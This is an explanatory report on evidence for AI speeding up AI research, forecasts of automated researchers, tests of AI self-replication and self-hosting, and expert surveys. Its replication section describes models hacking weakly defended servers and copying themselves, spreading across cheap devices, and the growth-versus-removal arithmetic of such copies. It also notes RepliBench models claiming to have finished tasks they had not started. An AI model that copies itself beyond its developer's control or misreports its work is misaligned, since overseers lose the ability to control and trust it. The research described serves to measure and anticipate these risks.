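Suppose that researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding, and that AI helps them with nothing else. If code and other work combine in a Cobb–Douglas function, an increase in code by a factor M raises each person's research output by

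U = M^β

With β at 0.5 and M at 8, U is about 2.8.

Code might be easier or harder to substitute for other work than this function assumes. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 1 in the Cobb–Douglas case and lower when neither kind of work can easily replace the other. Kwa found that σ hardly affects the result.

| σ | Coding speedup per hour needed for 8x code | Share of time now spent coding | Research output per person |
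|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

In the first row, more code helps little without more of everything else, so researchers move most of their time away from coding. To still produce eight times as much code, they need AI to make each hour of coding 23 times as productive, which frees a lot of time for other work. In the last row, more code is a good replacement for other work, so researchers code almost all the time and need a much smaller gain per hour. The two effects nearly cancel out when code output has risen about sevenfold or eightfold, so the result would be less stable at other values.

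Kwa then allowed for AI speeding up work on routine code more than work on code where mistakes have serious consequences. This lowered the estimate to between 2.3x and 2.7x.

The larger uncertainty is whether a line of code still accomplishes as much as it used to. In METR's first trial with open-source developers, those using AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for comparable jobs. Dividing by Kwa's middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the increase in research output per person to about twofold. But Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase, because output per person more than tripled between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, when AI was already writing most of the code.

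Researchers may also be writing programs of little value, such as an elaborate web page for a check they will run once, or coding more because it has become more fun. Kwa's central estimate after weighing these problems is about 2.5x. However, the estimate counts only AI's help with code. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as productive, the Cobb–Douglas result would rise from 2.8x to 3.2x.

Research also depends on compute, so Kwa uses a rule from Greenblatt in which research speed grows with the 0.55 power of labour. Under this rule, 2.8 times as much labour makes research about 1.8 times as fast. If better methods and more training compute each normally contribute half of the models' progress, eight times as much code would therefore make the models improve only about 40% faster.

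### The threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle risks from more capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the speedup comes from AI automating research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

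Over the year, Anthropic has publicly described itself as getting closer to the threshold. In April it wrote that it was well short of a sustained doubling due to AI. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report described research as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic added that it was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered further improvement. In early November, it wrote in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

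METR could compare the August report with a private version. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2x. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

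METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also thought the public version understated the acceleration.

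Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has crossed the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. The policy's wording partly supports this, because Anthropic only has to expect a doubling, and its own filing suggests that it nearly does. But METR's baseline is the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. If that pace was faster than METR's baseline, Anthropic's acceleration under the policy is lower than METR's figure. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, while the policy covers capabilities overall.

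The second condition is also ambiguous. If AI has to account for the whole doubling, a 1.9x acceleration that is 80% due to AI falls short, because AI's share amounts to only about 1.7x. If AI only has to be the main cause, Anthropic is very close to the threshold or past it. But the difference between 1.9x and 2.1x has little practical importance, and the measurements are far too imprecise to detect it.

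### What a doubled pace requires of researchers

Cotra also uses METR's result to estimate how much AI is helping Anthropic's researchers. If training compute grows at its usual rate, all of the extra progress must come from better algorithms. To double the overall pace, algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

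If labour and compute for experiments are equally important, as in a simple Cobb–Douglas function, labour has to grow by the square of the desired speedup, so a 2x to 3x speedup requires 4x to 9x as much labour. Faster research then uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping the same pace requires more and more labour. Cotra thinks the labour uplift might need to be about 10x after several months of faster progress.

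Cotra suggests a comparison with researchers who live through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is worth much more than ten times as many employees, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

This is hard to reconcile with Kwa's estimate. Going from 2.5x in the spring to 10x in October would require researchers' productivity to quadruple in about five months. Such steep growth is possible, since the uplift they reported tripled in that time. But if they still exaggerate as much as Todd thought they did in the spring, their reported 12x corresponds to an actual uplift of about 5x. That would be roughly enough to produce the 1.7x pace attributable to AI on METR's figures, before allowing for the easy ideas running out. An uplift of 10x therefore looks high, but even about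 5x would be well above what most outside forecasters expected.

Cotra is more concerned that the acceleration could compound, as better models speed up work on their successors. A naive extrapolation would then lead to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the details. Still, a doubled pace does not by itself show that the acceleration will compound, because a burst of progress that later fades would look the same for the first several months.

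### How far the result extends beyond Anthropic

METR's assessment covers one company. The OpenAI and Google figures that Naam compared measure how much work AI does at those companies, not how fast their models are improving, so they can neither confirm nor contradict a doubling. The 1.4x that METR got with every developer's models is closer to a test of the doubling, and it suggests that the acceleration across the industry is smaller or that Anthropic's is overstated.

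A speedup at one company is enough to affect forecasts of when a milestone first arrives. If Anthropic really is improving its models twice as fast, it could build the first automated researcher while its competitors are still at the old pace. Having data from only one company is more of a problem for showing that AI caused the speedup, because other things at the company were changing too. AI would be a much more convincing explanation if METR found the same pattern at several companies with different hiring and compute.

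### The AI Futures Project's November forecasts

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that its timelines had become only slightly shorter. Three months later, five days after METR's assessment appeared, the group published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group interprets METR's estimates to mean that AI is speeding up progress 1.7x, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Its model had given a probability of less than 4% to a speedup that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, which are the most aggressive in the group.

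Others had made the same mistake. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised by METR's result. Anthropic had already published similar estimates in system cards, the documents that accompany its new models. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks earlier, gave a speedup of at least 1.5x, and one for a Haiku model gave about 1.7x.

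Lifland and colleagues used several methods to work out when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would now arrive.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff members' reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
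| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7x speedup | February 2027 |

The first method assumes that progress continues at its recent pace without further help from automation. Only one of its two dates accounts for uncertainty in the parameters. The fourth method's later date uses the uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, while its earlier date assumes that AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, so the whole speedup has come since then. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements can sustain an intelligence explosion without more chips.

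The last method gives the earliest date because it includes further acceleration from automation. In its median run, AI had already matched a typical researcher's research taste by September 2026. TasteVal makes that plausible for problems with a visible score, but the agents in the open-ended experiments did not choose and judge their experiments nearly as well. When the group also required a 1.2x speedup in May, the dates moved later, because the speedup grows more slowly in those runs than in most others that reach 1.7x in November.

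Filtering the model in this way is risky. It discards more than 960 of every thousand runs with Kokotajlo's parameters and bases the forecast on the rest. This is the correct procedure if the model is sound and the real world happens to fall in the tail of its distribution. But a result so unlikely under the model is also a reason to suspect the model, and the surviving runs may match the 1.7x for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation of the error and reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain mistakes, though probably none that would overturn the main conclusions.

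All the forecasters now expect a SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of one before 2029. The forecasters' estimates of the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

METR's assessment was the biggest influence on these forecasts, so they share its weaknesses. If the true acceleration at Anthropic were 1.4x and AI caused 80% of it, AI would be speeding up progress about 1.3x, which is the top of the range Greenblatt had expected. Forecasters would then have had little reason to change their dates suddenly. The extrapolations from staff reports and the automation chart do not use METR's estimate and still give late 2027 to mid-2028, but they rely on Anthropic's accounts of itself.

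The different kinds of evidence are consistent enough to make a substantial acceleration at Anthropic likely. They support a SAR in 2027 less strongly, because AECI measures tasks with clear answers, and a SAR would also have to decide which questions to pursue. Research taste may improve along with benchmark scores, as the group's simplest extrapolation assumes. If it lags, Anthropic could keep improving its models at twice the old pace and still need its human researchers.

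## Tests of whether AI systems can host and sustain themselves

An AI that automates research could still run entirely on its developer's chips and budget. To host itself, it would need a copy of the model, computers to run it, money to pay for them, and the ability to keep going when equipment fails or someone tries to shut it down. Researchers have tested all four, but usually one or two at a time, supplying the rest themselves.

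### The parts of self-hosting, tested separately

In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, a set of 20 families of tasks that cover all four requirements. In one family, an AI agent signs up for an account with a cloud provider. In another, it has to install working copies of itself across a network of computers, and each copy has to be able to do the same. AISI ran the tests in a closed environment, with simulated payment companies and cloud providers where possible.

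The best of the seven models scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and above 50% on the hardest version of 9 families. The scoring is generous because a task counts as solved if any one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds on an average of one attempt in 15 will score about 50%.

AISI also compared the five best models on each component. They did well at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency, but were much weaker at setting up copies on new machines and keeping access to them. They also struggled with realistic protections around a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and a computer needs to run the model. They persuaded some simulated people to give them money, but all failed the kind of identity check that financial companies use. Some failures had causes other than a lack of ability, as some models claimed to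 have finished tasks they had not started, and some refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated.

AISI concluded that no model could yet do every part of autonomous replication. A model that fails some of the benchmark's tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but passing them all wouldn't prove that it can, because outside the test it would have to complete the steps in order without anyone noticing. An agent with one attempt at each of four steps and a 60% chance of success each time would get through all four only 13% of the time. A copy would also have to keep running, and with a 1% risk of shutdown every day, it would have less than a 3% chance of lasting a year.

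Scores have risen quickly. On the 11 of the benchmark's 20 task families covered by AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in about spring 2027. The benchmark would then stop being useful, but that date doesn't predict when self-hosting will start, because the average hides weak components. In the third quarter of 2025, the best models still had trouble installing themselves on new machines and staying there.

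### Copying onto a prepared machine

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole copying process using open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 2024 they reported that a Llama model had made a running copy of itself in 5 of 10 trials and a Qwen model in 9 of 10. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 32 systems, of which 11 succeeded.

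A copy counted only if it ran separately from the original, responded to requests and had all the same functions. Each system got ten trials and no instructions about how to proceed. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. The total of 11 systems therefore includes one that succeeded in one of its ten trials.

Critics objected that the task was fairly trivial. The AI had to copy files, install missing software, start some programs and fix errors, all of which language models do routinely. The researchers provided a second machine that the AI could reach, with the basic software already installed. The AI did not have to pay for the machine, and nobody tried to find the copy. METR's standard for autonomous replication also requires an AI to earn money and use it to buy more computing power, which the Fudan researchers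 did not test.

The objection is right about self-hosting, but the study is still useful evidence about tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models and reported that these could do only a few of the key steps in replication. Pan and colleagues gave weaker models different agent software, which made them plan three steps ahead and list what was still missing. Some of these models completed the whole process. When a company reports that its model cannot yet replicate, the limit may therefore be in the company's set-up.

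Later in 2025, *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) proposed grading persistence separately from copying. An AI earns full credit only if its copies last and work on different kinds of computer system, so one copy running on one prepared machine earns partial credit.

### Results from 2026

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, made the task harder by requiring the AI to break into the second machine before copying anything to it. Their organisation, Palisade Research, tested three generations of models from each of two companies. Because these models run only on their developers' servers, they could not copy themselves and instead installed an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B.

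| Model | Released | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |

Open-weight models were nearly as successful. Qwen3.5-122B copied itself in 19% of the runs it did not refuse, and the smaller but newer Qwen3.6-27B did so in 33%.

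Copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, a model started on a server in Canada and spread to three others, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours 41 minutes without human help. But in repeated trials, Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third. At those rates, an AI with one attempt at each step would make all three copies in about one of every thousand runs.

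The conditions were still easy. Each target had one simple weakness and no defences, and it already had the expensive chips that the model needed. The researchers also told the AI to replicate, and as of December 2025, AISI had found no evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously. The table is good evidence that the technical skill improved very quickly between 2025 and 2026, but it cannot show when AI systems could host themselves, because the test left out money and long-term survival.

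AI companies now have less reason to test regularly for autonomous replication. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but downgraded it in 2024 and removed it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company can release a model.

Anthropic's researchers have studied whether an AI could spread without a data centre. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that models with up to 30 billion parameters can do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole process. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers set up eight cloud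 computers to behave like cheap household devices and started the AI on one of them. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials.

Zhou and Freeman extrapolated from the past improvement of small models and projected that they would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Small models may also do better together than alone. When small models left notes for later copies of themselves, the success rate on one set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

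Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, replied that the researchers had engineered the experiment to succeed. Their own software launched the AI, they told it to spread, and the target machines did not require a login. Zhou and Freeman themselves call the tests simplified. Their date is for when small models match GLM-5.2 on these tests, and they say only that actual replicators "may be possible soon after".

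### What an AI would have to earn

If an AI rents its computers, the minimum hardware it has to pay for depends mainly on how much memory its model needs. At one byte per parameter, a model with 122 billion parameters needs 122 GB for its weights, plus some memory for the text it is processing. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-122B on two 80 GB chips and Qwen3.6-27B on one.

The next table extends this to a trillion parameters, a size that open-weight models reached in 2025, and to 5 trillion, which Nolan gives as a rough size for some of the largest closed models. The costs are based on an illustrative rental price of $3 per chip per hour and scale in proportion to it. For the two largest models, the number of chips is rounded up to fill whole eight-chip servers.

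| Parameters | Memory for weights | 80 GB chips | Cost per hour | Cost per 30 days |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 27 billion | 27 GB | 1 | $3 | $2,160 |
| 122 billion | 122 GB | 2 | $6 | $4,320 |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 16 | $48 | $34,560 |
| 5 trillion | 5,000 GB | 64 | $192 | $138,240 |

If the trillion-parameter model does online jobs that pay $100 each, and customers accept and pay for one job in five, it needs 346 paid jobs a month to pay for its own installation. It therefore has to attempt about 1,730 a month, or 58 a day. One installation can run many agents at once, and with 30 of them, each has to attempt about two jobs a day and earn $1.60 an hour. To pay for a second installation as well, they would have to earn twice as much.

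An hourly target of $1.60 is far below what most human freelancers would accept, so rent is probably not the main obstacle. Finding 58 jobs a day and collecting the money may be much harder. AISI thought in 2025 that the identity checks would largely keep models out of the ordinary financial system unless people helped them, though it expected better image generators to make the checks less effective. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that Claude Opus 4.5 could not yet run a profitable vending machine. Models have improved a lot since then, but none of the replication experiments required an AI to cover its costs with money earned from real customers.

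An AI could avoid the problem if a person paid its bills, or if it ran on other people's devices. Zhou and Freeman's team split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes, though it ran slowly. The boxes cost about $55 each, or $825 in total, which would rent one data-centre chip for 11 days at the assumed price. An AI that took over such devices would pay nothing, but it would have to survive their owners' attempts to remove it.

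Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double every few days. If it doubled every three days, the population would grow by 26% a day, and defenders would have to remove about 21% of the copies every day to stop the growth. Air and colleagues used targets with no defences, so their success rates can't be used to predict whether defenders would succeed.

### Small open models and large closed ones

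How soon a model could host itself depends heavily on which model it is. An open-weight model can download its own weights, and a small one can run on a single chip or a collection of cheap devices. The strongest closed models are better at almost every other step, but their developers keep the weights on guarded servers. Such a model would have to copy several thousand gigabytes of data out of those servers, then find dozens of data-centre chips to run on. When it could host itself therefore depends at least as much on the developer's security as on the model's abilities, and if the security holds, it may never do so.

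A closed model could more easily set up an independent copy of a weaker open model, as in Air and colleagues' experiment. It could also copy the agent software that sends it requests, but Pan and colleagues point out that this copy would stop working once the developer turned off the model's servers, so it would not be self-hosted.

In December 2025, AISI used outside data to estimate that open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed ones. At that lag, open-weight models should have matched the replication skills of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, between June and October. GLM-5.2's results fit that estimate, although it was tested differently from Opus 4.6. Small open-weight models are therefore likely to be the first to sustain themselves on machines they do not pay for, perhaps in 2027, unless defenders remove them faster than they spread. The tests provide much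 less basis for estimating when an AI will earn enough money to support itself.

On the forecasting website Metaculus, the question *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024) had only three forecasters in October 2025, and their combined estimate was May 13, 2026. Air and colleagues published their results six days before that date. The forecast was almost exactly right if self-replication only requires breaking into a weakly protected server and starting a copy there. If the AI also has to support itself, none of these experiments had shown it by that date.

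### What self-sufficiency adds

Cotra's *Planned Obsolescence* post lists the tasks that a self-sufficient population of AI systems would have to perform without human help. Just to keep running, it would need robots to repair, and eventually replace, power plants, data centres and chips. It could grow at first by making its software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same hardware. To grow further, it would have to mine very pure quartz, make silicon wafers, etch them into chips, and build new data centres and power plants. Over longer periods, it would need new sources of energy and raw materials, and protection against solar storms and its own pollution.

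Most forecasters who give dates for both automated research and self-sufficiency therefore expect self-sufficiency later, since AI can do research on existing computers. Cotra thinks the delay will be short. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks will hold up adoption within the AI industry for more than a couple of years after AI has the skills. The industry is already automating itself eagerly, and AI companies could take over slower parts of the supply chain.

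In his debate with Cotra (Cotra and Lee), Timothy B. Lee expects physical work to take much longer than software. One of his examples is the delivery robot company Starship, whose robots worked well when he saw them six years earlier. The company has grown since, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though he thinks they needed no major breakthrough. Lee estimates that going from a good humanoid robot prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, durable robots would take 10 to 20 years.

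Cotra gives a rough figure of about 10,000 humanoid robots a year for current production, and thinks a reasonably sized AI civilisation would need millions of robot bodies. The table shows how long it would take to build different numbers of robots, starting from that rate, if production grew steadily and no robots wore out.

| Robots built in total | Production doubles every year | Production triples every year |
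|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 million | 10 years | 7 years |
| 100 million | 13 years | 9 years |
| 1 billion | 17 years | 11 years |

Cotra's median for production parity, mid-2032, is about five and a half years away. Even if production tripled every year, factories would have made only about 2 million humanoid robots by then. Her date therefore requires faster growth, or specialised machines doing much of the work. Robots could also speed up production by building more robots. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* mostly leaves this feedback loop out of its analysis but predicts that it will eventually become crucial. Cotra also considers a route that needs few robots, in which superintelligent AI designs tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

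Repair could matter more than production. A fleet of 10 million robots that last ten years needs a million replacements a year. If each robot lasts only a week, as in Lee's example of an elbow motor that wears out, the same fleet needs 520 million a year. Today's humanoid robots also have much less sensitive hands than people. Cotra thinks the robots' main limitation is poor control software, which AI progress could fix, while Lee puts more weight on hands, energy use and durability.

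They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if every employee of the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this work because demand for chips is so high, and that more capable AI will learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. Her answer is stronger for chip factories than for the mines and small companies that supply them, where automating each job is less profitable. For those, she relies on general-purpose robots.

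Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest. This would make the companies far more productive without making AI self-sufficient. For example, a mine that can't run without its one remaining mechanic would still produce nothing if people were removed.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Possible by early 2031, more likely than not by early 2036 |
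| Cotra, spring 2026 | AI production parity | Median mid-2032 |
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | Parity in the AI industry and in war | Median late 2034 |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Less than 10% within 20 years, median 50 years |

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research forecasts a broader milestone that covers mining, manufacturing, construction and hardware research, as well as everything that helps to win wars, such as strategy and logistics. It allows a short period for converting existing robots and factories to new uses. His median for this milestone is almost four years after his median for parity in AI research. Cotra's two forecasts are compatible, but the later one implies a median for bare self-sufficiency even earlier than mid-2032, because bare self-sufficiency comes before parity.

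The three forecasters did not have METR's October assessment of Anthropic when they made these estimates. Faster AI research would be a reason to move their dates earlier, but by less than the dates for AI research itself, because it does not immediately produce more factories or robots. Lee's forecast would change least, since he had said he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years.

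Cotra wants someone to count the people the AI industry and its suppliers cannot do without, and to track how the number changes. She guesses that it is now in the tens of millions, and Lee agrees. He expects AI could run a society through willing people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. Cotra thinks the count will matter long before it reaches zero, because once AI depends on only a few thousand people, it might get by with a small group of willing or coerced helpers.

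## Surveys, forecasting panels and individual forecasts

Cotra and Lee discussed the same robots and factories, but their estimates were decades apart because no measurement settles how quickly people will automate a mine or a chip factory. Most AI forecasts depend on similar judgements. Researchers gather them by surveying many people at once or questioning a fixed panel repeatedly, and some well-known forecasters publish their own probabilities. The resulting dates run from next year to the next century, both because people disagree about AI and because they have answered very different questions.

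### How the question changes the answer

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, with responses from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that by 2047 "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and a 50% chance that machines could do the same for every occupation by 2116. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

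Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so differences between respondents are unlikely to explain the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. Respondents may have given a later date for all occupations because they had just considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Also, only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The forecast date for automating the job of AI researcher was also later than 2047, the forecast date for machines to outperform people at every task, including AI research.

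A second experiment within the survey changed only the form of the question. Half of the respondents received probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years, while the other half received periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and supplied the probabilities. For machines that beat people at every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, or by about 2040, compared with 34 years, or by about 2057, for the second group. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

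Grace and colleagues calculated this date by fitting a probability curve to each person's three answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reached 50%. The result can differ from the date given by the middle respondent, because people who expect a very long wait lower the average probability for every earlier year.

Changes between surveys are more informative than the dates themselves, provided that the questions stay the same. In 2022, the same method gave 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. The date for tasks moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then became thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT. This shift is probably real, since both surveys used the same mixture of question forms. But it is smaller than the 17-year difference between the two forms in 2023, so the surveys can show that researchers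 came to expect AI sooner, but not very precisely when they expect it.

### A panel with repeated questions

The Forecasting Research Institute has run a series of surveys since 2025 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, so named for their unusual accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

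The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026. Panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces.

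The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave a median chance of 80%, and their median year was 2047.

These years leave out the remaining 20%. Someone with exactly the median expert's views would put the overall chance of AGI at 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance would reach 50% in about 2057, seven years after the headline date.

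The LEAP panel's forecast of 2050 is later than the 2023 survey's 2047, even though LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and its forecasters had seen another two and a half years of progress. This does not necessarily mean that experts have become more sceptical, because the 2023 survey was about what would be feasible, while LEAP requires a product to be on sale at a limited price and a majority of panellists to agree that it qualifies. A footnote to the LEAP results also gives a different definition of AGI, in which AI beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

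Asking forecasters what a panel will conclude makes it possible to score predictions about a vaguely defined event, but the answers are easy to misread. In an early round, LEAP's members estimated what share of the panel would say that progress up to 2030 had been slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented these shares as the probabilities of the three scenarios. But a panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 28% of colleagues to call it slow. After readers pointed out the error, the institute corrected its report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*.

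A single median also hides a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. A reader who knew which expert to trust would therefore still face about half of the uncertainty.

### Questions about self-improvement

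AGI surveys are of little use for predicting when AI will speed up its own development, because AI could automate AI research long before it can do every office job. Grace and colleagues asked about the effect more directly by having respondents judge an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer was that the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median probability that global technological progress would speed up dramatically was 20% within two years of machines beating people at every task, and 80% within thirty years.

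METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports a small pilot study from 2025, in which METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. For example, if it had grown tenfold a year over those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year over the two-year period. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

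The last two-year period that counts before the deadline covers 2027 and 2028, so if 2027 brought only a normal year's growth, 2028 would have to bring five years' worth. A forecaster could therefore expect an intelligence explosion in late 2028 and still give a low probability. METR later estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, but that is less than the threefold pace required here, and METR measured progress on a different scale.

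Participants also estimated the probability of acceleration assuming that AI had already passed certain tests. If AI outperformed human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18% while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%, which removed most of the disagreement between the groups. Assuming that AI beat people at the day-long problems in RE-Bench made little difference, since many participants already expected this by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the pilot's experts thought the acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

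The pilot had only eight participants, so its median lies halfway between the middle two answers, and replacing one person could change it considerably. METR also found signs that participants had understood the question in different ways. The pilot is more useful for identifying evidence that would change forecasters' minds than for its percentages. For that purpose, month-long research projects deserve more attention than another short coding test.

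For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025, looking for reasons rather than dates. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up programmers, then handles parts of a project, and finally runs the whole research cycle.

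The interviewees disagreed about how hard the last part would be. Most researchers at leading companies saw a fairly clear path of gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Fifteen interviewees distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often thought that having the ideas would be harder to automate. Two thought the difficulty was in recognising which ideas are good, since AI can already generate any number of them. The AI Futures Project builds a similar distinction, between coding and research taste, into its model.

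### Forecasts by named individuals

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave one of the most specific individual forecasts in May 2026. His *Automating AI Research* puts the chance of AI R&D with no human involvement at 30% by the end of 2027 and 60% or more by the end of 2028. The test is whether a frontier model could train its own successor. Taking the 2028 figure as 60%, the chance that this happens in 2028 if it has not happened by the end of 2027 is about 43% (30/70).

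Clark bases the forecast on public benchmarks of the separate skills that AI research requires. For example, the best score on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce a paper's results from its code, rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Clark argues that the field advances mainly by making systems larger and fixing whatever breaks, which takes much more engineering than inspiration. Clark does not expect the milestone in 2027, mainly because some research needs original ideas and AI had not yet shown many. If AI has not reached the milestone by the end of 2028, Clark will conclude that present methods have some fundamental deficiency.

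This milestone may be easier to reach than a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). A model that could train a slightly better successor, slowly and at great expense, would meet Clark's description, but its developer would still want to keep the human researchers. Such a model could have reached what Cotra calls adequacy but not parity. Ryan Greenblatt's forecast for AI research that same spring was for parity.

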